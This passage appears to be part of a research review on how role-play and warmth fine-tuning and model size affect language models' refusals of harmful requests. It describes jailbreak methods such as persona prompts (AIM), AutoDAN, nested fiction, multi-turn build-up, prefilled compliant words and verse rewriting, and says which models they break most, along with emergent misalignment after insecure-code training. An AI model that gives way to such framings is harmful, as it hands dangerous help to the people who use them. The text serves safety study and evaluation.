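Zhao and colleagues measured the effect for role-play in *Beware of Your Po!*, the source of the *Kung Fu Panda* example. They trained 95 copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, each on a different character from RoleBench. In this dataset, characters respond to general instructions in their own voice and answer questions about their own lives. The average role-playing score, which measures overlap with reference replies, rose from 19.62 to 27.32. On the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, the average refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%.

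Refusal rates varied widely between characters. Among ten that the researchers studied more closely, the copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of harmful requests. Gaston, the vain hunter in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%, Stephen Hawking 88.9% and Queen Catherine 94.0%. All the copies started from the same parameters, so the differences must come from the characters' training data or from chance variation between training runs.

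This looks like a shift of persona, with the model becoming more like the villain it plays. But a villain's lines also differ from a physicist's in content and style. Zhao and colleagues found that the Gaston lines their method marked as risky were more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest of his lines. Comparing villains with heroes therefore can't separate the effect of persona from the effects of content and style. *Too Good to be Bad*, a 2025 paper, found that safety training makes models less convincing as villains. Training a model to be a convincing villain may therefore undo some of that safety training.

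The drop in refusals is probably larger than the increase in real harm. GPT-4o, the only judge, decided whether each reply explicitly rejected the question. One test question asked what would happen if the user gave their mother bleach to drink. The original model explained the dangers at length, while the fine-tuned Gaston joked that no one drinks like Gaston. The joke is a bad answer because it leaves out the warning, but it doesn't help the user poison anyone. The original model's warning is a much better answer, but it isn't clearly a refusal either.

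The experiment also lacks two comparisons that would help explain the drop. The researchers put role profiles into the original model's system prompt but reported only the role-playing score for that condition, not the refusal rate. They also did not train a copy on the same questions with plain answers. Without these figures, it is impossible to say how much of the 24-point drop comes from the characters and how much from fine-tuning in general. The earlier results with Alpaca and Dolly suggest that fine-tuning in general could account for a considerable part.

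### Ten characters in three models

Zhao and colleagues then trained three base models on the ten characters, of whom four were mostly good, four mostly bad and two hard to classify. They used both full-parameter fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and learns a small addition to some of them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, their version of LoRA learns two thin matrices with 262,144 numbers in total, instead of changing all 16.8 million.

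The table gives average refusal rates in percent. The harmful requests come from three test sets, and the jailbreaks are five methods of disguising such requests. SaRFT is the researchers' remedy, which the next part explains.

| Model and training | Harmful requests: original | Fine-tuned | With SaRFT | Jailbreaks: original | Fine-tuned | With SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, full | 95.1 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 78.8 | 46.1 | 62.5 |
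| LLaMA-3-8B, LoRA | 95.1 | 83.3 | 93.6 | 78.8 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 94.3 | 81.3 | 92.0 | 45.6 | 47.3 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 94.3 | 83.0 | 92.9 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, full | 98.1 | 91.4 | 95.2 | 30.4 | 35.9 | 39.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LoRA | 98.1 | 85.7 | 97.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 | 30.7 |

Refusals of plain harmful requests fell in all six cases. LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, and it reduced refusals less in Llama but more in Gemma.

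The effect on jailbreak resistance varied by model and training method. Full-parameter training sharply reduced Llama's resistance but slightly increased Qwen's. It also increased Gemma's, while LoRA reduced it. Gemma's increase comes almost entirely from a jailbreak that hides the request in a cipher, where refusals rose from 25.0% to 77.5%. Against AutoDAN, which generates disguised prompts automatically, refusals fell from 31.0% to 12.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that role-play training damages a model's ability to read encoded text, which would mean that the model became less capable rather than safer.

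The jailbreak closest to a character card is AIM, a well-known persona prompt. After full-parameter training, Llama's refusal rate on AIM fell by 47 percentage points, from 100% to 53.2%, while its refusal rate on plain AdvBench requests fell by 22. Qwen's rates fell by 24 and 11 points. Gemma rarely refused AIM even before training. Character training therefore seems to weaken refusals more when the prompt also contains a persona, which matters because most role-players who use a fine-tuned model also give it a character card.

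These models have at most 9 billion parameters, and each went through its training data only once, with replies cut off at 128 tokens. Each safety test gave the model a single request, whereas people often role-play for hours. A character might refuse the first harmful request but comply with one later in the scene, or the reverse.

### Keeping the model close to the original

SaRFT, short for Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning, looks for training samples that seem likely to weaken safety and limits how far the model can move on them. It finds them by calculating how probable the same reply y to a prompt x is under three conditions. The reference, π_ref, is the original model without a system prompt. For π_role, the researchers add the character's profile. For π_unsafe, they add the profile and instructions to disregard morality and honesty. Each sample then gets two scores:

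s_role = log [π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The reason for using log-ratios comes from the theory behind preference training. Imagine a model that seeks replies with a high reward r but pays a penalty for moving away from the reference. The best such model is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by π_ref and taking logarithms gives

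log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

For a given prompt, a larger log-ratio means the model behaves as if the reply had a higher reward. A high s_role means the reply suits the character, and a high s_unsafe means it suits an unsafe version of the character. SaRFT flags a sample when s_unsafe exceeds s_role.

Suppose one of Gaston's replies has a log-probability of −40 under the reference, −34 with his profile and −31 with the unsafe instructions. Its role score is −34 − (−40) = 6 and its unsafe score is −31 − (−40) = 9. SaRFT flags the reply because its unsafe score is higher. Both scores subtract the same reference value, so the rule only tests whether the reply is more probable with the unsafe instructions than with his profile. Here it is e³, or about 20, times as probable.

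The method doesn't delete flagged samples. It minimises

L = L_CE + λ L_KL,

where L_CE is the ordinary training loss over all samples, and λ sets the weight of a second term that covers only the flagged ones:

L_KL = Σ p_θ(y | x) log [p_θ(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)].

Here p_θ is the model in training and p_ref is the original model. This term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The model still learns from Gaston's flagged lines, but the penalty pulls its replies towards the original model's. SaRFT flagged 41.3% of Gaston's samples and 40.4% of Freddy Krueger's, but only 19.7% of Stephen Hawking's.

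Under full-parameter training, the remedy recovered 64% of the lost refusals of plain harmful requests in Llama, 82% in Qwen and 56% in Gemma, with almost no change in role-playing scores. Under LoRA it recovered 87% to 91%, but lost 14% to 20% of the improvement in role-playing. The role-playing scores measure overlap with reference text, so Gaston could still have become less enjoyable to talk to. The researchers also set λ separately for each character and model, so anyone training a new character would have to find a suitable value again.

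In an additional test, applying the penalty to randomly chosen samples raised Llama's refusals of plain requests from 73.0% to 82.9%, about 70% of the way to SaRFT's 87.1%. Most of the benefit for these requests therefore comes from staying close to the original model, whichever samples the penalty covers. Against jailbreaks, random selection did almost nothing (46.4%, compared with 46.1% without a penalty), so nearly all of the gain came from choosing the right samples.

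### Forgetting and the content of the data

As one of their comparison methods, Zhao and colleagues mixed ordinary refusals into the character dialogue used for training. Under full-parameter training, this raised the average refusal rate from 73.0% to 76.7% in Llama and from 81.3% to 82.7% in Qwen, but lowered it from 91.4% to 87.8% in Gemma. These results suggest that the lack of refusals in character dialogue is not the only reason it weakens them. One possible explanation is that the model learned to refuse as an assistant but still complied as Gaston.

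*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Kuaishou, provides the clearest evidence that character training can also strengthen refusal. The team trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B to play characters in a game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters in the training dialogues, and another model played the users. Some simulated users were uncooperative or tried to manipulate the character, so the training data included examples of characters handling such attempts.

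After supervised training, the 8B model's scores out of 100 rose from 82.0 to 97.7 for avoiding political topics, from 95.2 to 97.9 for refusing sexual content, and from 42.5 to 73.5 for resisting attempts to pull it out of its role. The 4B model also improved on all three.

The same training halved the 8B model's overall score on a test of using software tools, from 24.8 to 12.5. On the part of the test that measures whether a model declines to call a tool when none is suitable, its score fell from 79.7 to 9.0. The model had become much worse at declining something the training data didn't cover, even though it had become better at declining what its characters declined in that data. The researchers later restored the overall tool-use score to 24.8 by training the original model to imitate the character model on its own replies, and the refusal scores stayed high.

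Forgetting can therefore occur without loss of refusals, and the content of the dialogue strongly affects whether refusals increase or decrease. But the evidence comes from the developers' own tests, which put single requests to characters from their game. Avoiding politics is a business requirement more than a safety measure, and staying in role is partly a role-playing skill. Wang and colleagues report no tests of dangerous instructions like those in AdvBench, or of whether the models also refused harmless requests more often.

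*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning to build a safe role into the model's parameters as a defence against jailbreaks. Character training doesn't have to weaken refusal, because the character can be one that declines harmful requests.

### Is a warm tone to blame?

Many characters that people talk to are affectionate companions rather than villains. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, isolated this style by rewriting the model's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models, four of them open-weight, on the rewritten conversations.

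On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', and the gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief. Training two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style barely reduced their accuracy or even improved it, so the warmth itself caused the extra errors. Yet the warm models refused the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench about as often as the originals did.

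Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on replies rewritten to be warm. This raised the share of harmful requests answered without a refusal in two of the four. They then rewrote the users' side of the same conversations to be blunt and sceptical, and made the replies both warm and calming. Compared with the original models, all four models trained on this version were warmer and answered a smaller share of harmful requests without a refusal.

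Results from ready-made datasets of equal size support the same conclusion. After training on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of emotional conversations, Qwen2.5-7B answered 75.0% of harmful requests without a refusal, up from 40.0%. The figure was 55.3% after training on emotional-support conversations and 36.0% after training on dialogues with disagreeable users. All three datasets involve emotional conversation, so the difference must come from what people say to each other. If warmth always comes with agreement in the training data, a model may learn the two together.

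The evidence that rewriting improves refusals is uncertain. In the main comparison with ordinary warmth training, only Llama-3.1-8B showed a significant difference in refusals of direct harmful requests after correction for testing four models. Cheung and Yang had used the same model and test to choose disagreeableness from ten personality settings. The model also had few refusals to preserve, since it answered 94.3% of the harmful requests before any of this training. A repeat with mental-health conversations gave stronger evidence, as every model improved significantly on at least one of two safety tests.

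They also counted refusals by looking for about 30 set phrases, which is especially unreliable here because training for tone changes the phrases a model uses. Ordinary warmth training reduced the overlap between the warmth and compliance directions inside all four models, including those that began to refuse less. This is a problem for their explanation that refusals fell because the two directions are similar.

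### Changing how the model learns

The same data can weaken refusals to different degrees depending on the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity data, using LoRA throughout. With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, models were about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks across objectives. At 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, attack success rose most steeply under ordinary supervised training and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

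RoleBench has about 1,700 samples per character, so one pass with replies of up to 128 tokens would include at most about 215,000 reply tokens. If the pattern carries over to character dialogue, the choice of objective starts to matter at roughly that number of tokens.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) did best at large budgets. It adds a term to the ordinary loss that rewards the model for making a preferred reply more probable than a rejected one:

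L = L_SFT − λ log σ( log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x) ).

Here L_SFT is the ordinary supervised loss, y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ is the rejected one. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the ORPO version of Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the test problems. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will connect such behaviour with being asked for it. With this method, the attack success rate was 9.3% and the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

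ORPO and ordinary supervised training differed in data as well as objective, since only ORPO's data included unsafe replies, marked as rejected. DPO was also trained with unsafe rejected replies and still did badly, so those replies alone don't explain ORPO's advantage.

Results for a KL penalty, the main ingredient of SaRFT, are inconsistent. Vennemeyer and colleagues write that the penalty consistently limited vulnerability, but on the mathematics dataset it had the highest attack success rate of the six training objectives, averaging 11.5% over all budgets compared with 8.5% for ordinary training. Their penalty had a weight of only 0.001, which may have been too small to help. On the other three datasets, the averages for all six objectives were between 10.8% and 12.4%, too close to distinguish.

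### A new persona, or weaker personas

Vennemeyer and colleagues also gave their models questionnaires about Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic traits. Ordinary training on 400,000 or more tokens of correct answers to mathematics problems made the models agree more with statements expressing these traits. ORPO and the KL penalty prevented this, but inoculation prompting did not, even though it kept jailbreaks from becoming more successful. A model's persona can therefore drift without a matching loss of refusals, so persona drift is at most part of the reason training weakens refusal.

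Harmful training data can cause much larger shifts. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, may start to behave badly on unrelated prompts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model takes on a darker character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that it also becomes worse at representing different characters.

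Researchers trained four large models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Each model then played 100 different people and, in each role, answered 30 questions about moral values ten times each. After training on insecure code, the differences between the personas' average answers grew by 70%, largely because the models chose more extreme ratings. GPT-4o, for instance, gave the highest or lowest possible rating 73% of the time, up from 19%.

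Answers within a persona also became less stable. Costa and Vicente measure stability as 1 divided by the average spread of repeated answers. It fell by 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code, meaning about four times as much spread. It also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning itself, although the insecure models lost more stability in every family. An earlier version of the work, with a partly different set of models, treated the effect as specific to harmful training, which is hard to maintain for stability given the later figures.

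When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the misaligned models, which had been trained on insecure code, gave high ratings to nearly everything when asked the same questions without a role. Their answers look more like the result of blurred distinctions between characters than of a switch to a villain.

These are questionnaire answers, not refusals, and role-play fine-tuning mostly uses harmless dialogue, so it is more like the secure-code control. Still, the two explanations predict different things for a model trained on Gaston's dialogue. If its default persona has shifted, it should boast more and refuse less even without a character card, and its activations should move along trait directions like those in *Persona Vectors*. If its personas have weakened, a card for Stephen Hawking should also work less reliably than before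 training.

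## What parameter count predicts about refusal

People who run role-play models on their own computers often choose small ones, because the parameters have to fit in memory. A model with "7B" in its name has about 7 billion parameters. Small models usually refuse plainly worded harmful requests less often than large models do, as many people believe. When the request is placed inside a framing such as role-play, the evidence conflicts, partly because researchers score different things and partly because the smallest models sometimes don't understand the framing.

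### Twelve models, plain and framed

The best support for the belief comes from *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026), which tested twelve models with 0.5B to 671B parameters. Each model received 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak prompts, some of which cast the model as a character without restrictions. An automated judge counted an attack as successful if the reply fulfilled the request.

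Pal also counted unclear replies, which neither clearly refuse nor comply. A reply can count as both unclear and a successful attack, because the judge may find harmful fragments in a confused answer. The table gives the results for the ten open-weight models. All figures are percentages except the rise, which is in percentage points, and the log-odds shift. The last column subtracts the unclear replies from the framed attack success rate, assuming that the judge wrongly counted every one of them as a success.

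| Model | Plain | Framed | Rise | Log-odds shift | Unclear | Framed minus unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8 | 70.8 | 59.0 | 2.90 | 31.1 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 51.2 | 42.4 | 2.39 | 12.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8 | 12.6 | 10.8 | 2.06 | 1.4 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0 | 65.6 | 49.6 | 2.30 | 24.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6 | 53.8 | 43.2 | 2.28 | 17.4 | 36.4 |
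| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 1.79 | 2.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.8 | 65.2 | 48.4 | 2.23 | 21.6 | 43.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | 4.8 | 25.4 | 20.6 | 1.91 | 9.2 | 16.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (47 billion) | 6.0 | 41.0 | 35.0 | 2.39 | 5.8 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 1.8 | 12.0 | 10.2 | 2.01 | 0.8 | 11.2 |

In the Qwen2.5 family, the success rate of framed attacks falls from 70.8% at 0.5B to 51.2% at 7B and 12.6% at 72B. The rate also falls with size in the Llama models. The twelve models rank in almost the same order on plain requests as on framed ones, so a plain test would have identified the weaker models but greatly understated how often they fail on framed requests.

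Even parameter count is ambiguous for some models. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion of them for any one token. It complied with framed requests far more often than the 70B models did, but its rate would be less unusual if models were compared by the parameters they use per token. The subject of the request also matters a lot. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 76% of the framed requests about fraud, but with 25% of those about chemical, biological or similar weapons. With about 80 requests per subject, each figure could be off by around 10 points, but the remaining gap would still be comparable to the one between the 7B and 72B models.

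### Why a similar shift costs small models more

The framings raised attack success by 59 points in the smallest Qwen model and by 10.8 in the largest, so they may seem to have affected the small model more than five times as strongly. Log-odds give a different answer. They are the logarithm of the odds, the number of successes for every failure, so adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. For the two Qwen models, the shifts are

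0.5B: ln(0.708/0.292) − ln(0.118/0.882) = 0.89 − (−2.01) = 2.90,

72B: ln(0.126/0.874) − ln(0.018/0.982) = −1.94 − (−4.00) = 2.06.

The framings therefore multiplied the odds of success by about 18 in the small model and 8 in the large one. The effect was still larger in the small model, but by a little over two times rather than five. Across all twelve models, the shifts in log-odds range from 1.7 to 2.9.

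Most of the remaining contrast comes from the models' different starting rates. If a framing multiplied the odds by ten in both models, the small model's rate would rise from 11.8% to about 57%, a gain of 45 points, while the large model's would rise from 1.8% to about 15%, a gain of 14 points.

As with role-play fine-tuning, how many refusals a model loses seems to depend on how firmly it refused beforehand. This is only an interpretation, because Pal measured success rates rather than firmness, but it suggests that the small models' main weakness exists before anyone adds a character or a scene.

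Percentage points are the right unit for someone worried about harm, because they measure how often replies are harmful. Log-odds are better for testing whether small models are especially sensitive to framings, and on that scale the evidence that they are is weak. The average shift in log-odds was 2.33 for the six smaller models and 2.00 for the six larger ones, a difference of 0.33 (95% interval 0.0 to 0.7).

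### Where the judge goes wrong

A low success rate is easy to distort with a few false alarms. Suppose the judge recognises a share s of the real successes and wrongly flags a share f of the other replies. If the true success rate is p, the observed rate is

observed = s·p + f·(1 − p), so p = (observed − f)/(s − f).

Pal didn't know the judge's error rates on these replies and tried s = 0.90 and f = 0.01. With those values, Qwen2.5-72B's plain rate falls from 1.8% to 0.9% and its framed rate rises from 12.6% to 13.0%, so its log-odds shift grows from 2.06 to 2.80. When all models are corrected, the difference between the averages for small and large models shrinks from 0.33 to 0.03. One wrongly flagged reply in a hundred would therefore be enough to account for nearly all of the extra sensitivity of small models.

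The judge is also least reliable on the weakest models, where framed success is highest. A person re-checked about 80 replies per model, and Pal measured the person's agreement with the judge using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B but only 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Across the twelve models, it fell as framed success rose, with a correlation of −0.96. Kappa does not show whether the judge overcounts or undercounts the weakest models' failures.

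Subtracting the unclear replies is a harsh way to allow for this. The models below 8 billion parameters, excluding Phi-3.5-mini, still average about 40%, compared with about 16% for the large ones. But within the Qwen family, the 0.5B and 7B models are at 39.7% and 38.9%, although the 7B model has 14 times as many parameters. All of the remaining decline is between 7B and 72B.

Pal also changed how the models ran at that point. Every model below 8 billion parameters ran locally in 4-bit form, which compresses each parameter to about a quarter of its usual size. The larger ones ran on online services, which may add their own filters. Sampling settings also differed, and the Llama comparison mixes two generations. Hosting alone doesn't make a model safe, since Mixtral ran on an online service and still had a stricter score of 35.2%. But Pal did not run the same model both ways, which is the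 obvious control. The results support a real gap between these models of up to 7B and most of the larger ones, but they give little support for a gradual improvement among the small ones.

### Studies with no steady trend

*HarmBench* (2024) looked for a size effect in six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It found no correlation within families, but large differences between them. Pal suggests that the two studies may conflict because many of the newer study's models are much smaller than those in *HarmBench*. This can't be the whole explanation, because the largest drop in the Qwen2.5 family falls between 7B and 72B, almost exactly the range that *HarmBench* covered.

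The largest recent comparison also found no general trend. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open-weight models from 3B to 235B, using five sets of harmful prompts and 56 jailbreak techniques. Gemma models became safer with size. In the gpt-oss, Qwen and Llama families, and in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the larger ones were less safe. (Distilled models learn from another model's replies, which is a complication of its own.)

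Among models too small for most other comparisons, size barely predicted average attack success. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models from 135 million to 5 billion parameters (63 in an earlier version of the work) with twelve kinds of attack and sampling turned off. The rank correlation between size and average attack success was +0.11, where +1 would mean that a larger model always did worse. The correlations were higher for AutoDAN (+0.44) and SimpleAdaptive (+0.50), two attacks that place the request in an elaborate readable prompt. Larger size therefore gave no protection against these two attacks and may have been a disadvantage.

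Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, got a different result in the same size range. Across the 13 models they tested below 4 billion parameters, size correlated slightly with safety on plain requests and more clearly under jailbreaks. But the trend had striking exceptions. Against DeepInception, which nests the request in several layers of fiction with different characters, TinyLlama-1.1B had an attack success rate of 40% and a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had 76%.

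Attack success can also rise with model size and then fall. *JailBound* (2026) reports that it peaked at 14 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 series, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Gemma, and was lower for both smaller and larger models. If this pattern is common, a researcher who tests only small models will tend to see attack success rise with size, and one who compares medium models with very large ones will see it fall.

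Niloy and Rahaman compared seven models and found that larger ones tended to be safer, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With so few models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time if size made no difference.

### How one pair of models can rank both ways

Which of two OpenAI open-weight models appears safer depends on the test. Li and colleagues ranked gpt-oss-20b as the safest of their 32 models, ahead of gpt-oss-120b. But in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues found the 120B model safer. When they rewrote 1,200 harmful requests as verse, the 20B model gave unsafe replies 23.3% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the 120B model. On the original prose, the rates were 3.9% and 0.8%.

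Attack success rates from different study designs may not measure the same quantity. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these rates can be compared only if the quantities being estimated are comparable and the measurements are valid. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing one medical treatment's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate, a mismatch that a larger sample would not fix.

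Li and colleagues score each model by its worst case: they take the highest success rate any attack variant achieved on each set of prompts, then average these maximums over the five sets. Scoring the same replies by their average across attacks can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, if a small model fails 30% of the time under each of five attacks, and a large model fails 5% of the time under four of them and 60% under the fifth, the large model has the lower average failure rate (16% versus 30%) but the higher worst case (60% versus 30%).

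Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct is an extreme example. Putting compliant words at the start of its reply raised the attack success rate from 0.6% to 96.5%, which is why it counts as highly vulnerable. Across models, attacks of this kind raised success rates by about 35 to 41 percentage points, while similar words at the end of the user's prompt raised them by only 3 to 5. The worst-case ranking therefore depends heavily on how often a model continues a harmful reply once it has begun. The work on shallow safety alignment found that this can differ greatly from how often the model begins one.

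The apparent effect of size also depends on what counts as part of the reply. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer is unsafe. On SORRY-Bench without any added attack text, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe responses to 7.0% of prompts and Qwen3-8B to 8.8% when both answered directly. When both reasoned first, the rates were 21.9% for Qwen3-32B and 15.6% for Qwen3-8B. Turning on reasoning, which any user can do, therefore reversed which of the two models appeared safer.

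Changing the attack can also reverse the ranking of two models. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a 1.6B StableLM chat model complied with 75.7% of plain harmful requests, compared with 18.6% for the 12B version. Under the AutoDAN attack, the 12B model complied more often, with 85.7% compared with 65.7% for the 1.6B model.

The choice of judge can also change how models compare. In the tests by Niloy and Rahaman, a keyword rule overstated Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate, making it look about as vulnerable as Llama-3.2-3B. When another language model judged the content of the same replies, the 3B model was clearly more vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 30.8% against 18.4% for the 8B model. The 8B versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 also appeared to differ greatly under the keyword rule, but that difference disappeared under the content judge.

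The same model can get very different results in different studies. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a framed attack success rate of 70.8% in Pal's test, but 14.9% when Wang and colleagues used a different set of human-written jailbreak prompts. On those prompts, the larger Qwen2.5-3B reached 31.1%, the reverse of Pal's trend. The two teams used different requests, prompts, judges and sampling settings, so it isn't possible to say which difference matters most. A 70% failure rate for a 0.5B model is hard to interpret without these details.

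### Why larger models might refuse more

A larger model may separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or refusals from compliance, more clearly in its activations. A framing would then have to shift those activations further before the model switched from refusing to complying. Pal looked for this clearer separation in Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5-0.5B, using 120 examples of refusal and 120 of compliance. Pal measured the separation with Cohen's d, the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group.

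In Phi-3.5-mini, d fell from 6.78 on plain requests to 3.97 on framed ones, so the two groups were still easy to tell apart. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it fell from 1.58 to 0.36, and the groups overlapped almost completely. This fits the idea, but the models differ in training as well as size. Many of the small model's replies were also too confused to label cleanly, which alone would make the groups overlap more. Comparing Phi-3.5-mini with Llama-3.2-3B would have removed most of the size difference.

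Less safety training is a simpler explanation. Makers of small models may put less work into refusals, or may spend a limited training budget on general ability. This could matter a lot, because models of similar size can differ widely in how often they refuse. In tests by Wang and colleagues on two models with about a billion parameters each, TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat-v1.0 complied with 71.4% of plain harmful requests and Llama-3.2-1B with 21.4%. Across all the models they tested, those trained on more text tended to give fewer harmful answers to plain requests (rank correlation −0.49). But those models didn't tend to be better at resisting SimpleAdaptive or Crescendo, an attack that builds up to the harmful request over several turns.

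Size might still help a model learn from safety training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that, on classification tasks such as spam detection, larger models were not consistently harder to fool without explicit safety training. After training on adversarial examples, larger models had learned more from each example, although they needed more computing power to reach the same robustness. If chat models behave similarly, larger ones would learn more from each example of refusal but would still need the training.

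### Why larger models might comply more

Many jailbreaks hide the request in a story, a set of rules or a cipher. To comply, a model has to work out what the user wants and then produce it in the required form, and larger models are usually better at both.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, gave no harmful replies to the AutoDAN or SimpleAdaptive attacks, while the 1B model gave them 87.1% and 92.9% of the time, respectively. On plain requests, which needed no decoding, the rates were much closer, at 12.9% for the 270M model and 22.9% for the 1B model. Since the smaller model gave harmful replies to some plain requests, it probably failed to understand the elaborate prompts rather than having learned to refuse them.

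To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues scored how relevant each reply was to the harmful goal. The model families that seemed most resistant to complex attacks gave the least relevant replies, and their relevance fell the most from plain to complex prompts. MobiLlama-0.5B complied with 52.9% of plain harmful requests but only 1.4% of those that the Crescendo attack built up over a conversation. This kind of low attack success rate comes from the model's inability to follow complex prompts, so attacks could succeed more often against a better version of the same small model.

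Poor ability also limits the harm when a small model does comply. Wang and colleagues found that several families of weak models repeated themselves heavily in replies that the judge classed as harmful. One TinyLlama model mostly repeated generic phrases, while larger models gave varied and ordered instructions. The HarmBench judge counts a clear attempt as a success even if the result wouldn't work, to separate willingness from skill. That is sensible for studying refusal, but it makes small models look more dangerous than a test of practical help would.

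The poetry experiment is the best-known evidence that understanding prompts better can make a model more likely to answer harmful ones. Bisconti and colleagues wrote 20 poems that hid harmful requests in metaphor. GPT-5 gave unsafe replies to 10% of them, the smaller GPT-5-mini to 5%, and GPT-5-nano to none. The team suggests, without having tested either explanation, that the smaller models may not have decoded the metaphors or may refuse when a request is unusual or ambiguous.

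With 20 poems, those percentages are two replies, one reply and none. The larger set of 1,200 rewritten requests is better evidence and gives the same order, at 6.1%, 3.7% and 1.5%. But the gpt-oss models show the reverse order, and among Anthropic's models the middle tier did worse than the top one. A model's maker predicted its results better than its size did. Bisconti and colleagues also describe the smaller models as refusing more often, although their judges used only the labels safe and unsafe. A reply that treats the poem as literature and misses the hidden request counts as safe, so a safer score doesn't necessarily mean more refusals.

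These mechanisms can operate together. A very small model may fail to understand a disguised request, a somewhat larger one may understand it but have too little safety training to refuse, and a still larger and better-trained one may recognise the disguise and refuse. This would produce a peak in the middle like the one in *JailBound*. Its position would depend on the difficulty of the disguise and the quality of the training, so there is no reason to expect it at a fixed parameter count.

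### The exception with 3.8 billion parameters

Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini resisted attacks far better in Pal's test than other models of its size. Framed attacks succeeded against it 25.4% of the time, less than half as often as against Llama-3.2-3B (53.8%) or Gemma-2-2B (65.2%). It also did better than Mixtral, which has more than ten times as many parameters.

Phi-3.5-mini's lead over Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B narrows on the stricter score but remains large, although Pal writes that it does not survive. With unclear replies removed, Phi-3.5-mini falls to 16.2%, Llama-3.2-3B to 36.4% and Gemma-2-2B to 43.6%. The lead shrinks from 28 points to 20 over Llama-3.2-3B and from 40 to 27 over Gemma-2-2B, and Phi-3.5-mini still has less than half the rate of either model. It still trails the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, but that gap shrinks proportionally more, from 8 points to 1.

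Wang and colleagues' results are a bigger challenge. Using jailbreak prompts written by people, they got harmful replies from Phi-3.5-mini in 28.0% of cases and from Llama-3.2-3B in only 16.9%. Their Phi-3.5-mini rate is close to Pal's, so most of the disagreement is about Llama-3.2-3B. Pal used random sampling for the Llama model but not for Phi-3.5-mini, whereas Wang and colleagues used it for neither. Sampling could therefore explain part of the difference, although the prompts and judges also differed.

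Wang and colleagues found that the two models' averages across all twelve attacks were almost equal, at 36.1% and 39.3%. Phi-3.5-mini is still a good counterexample to the idea that a model below 4 billion parameters must be easy to persuade, but it isn't reliably safer than every model of similar size.

### From jailbreaks to character chat

In all these experiments on framed requests, people wrote or optimised the framings to obtain harmful answers. Most character cards are written to make a conversation enjoyable, so the results don't measure how often a small model would produce something harmful during ordinary role-play.

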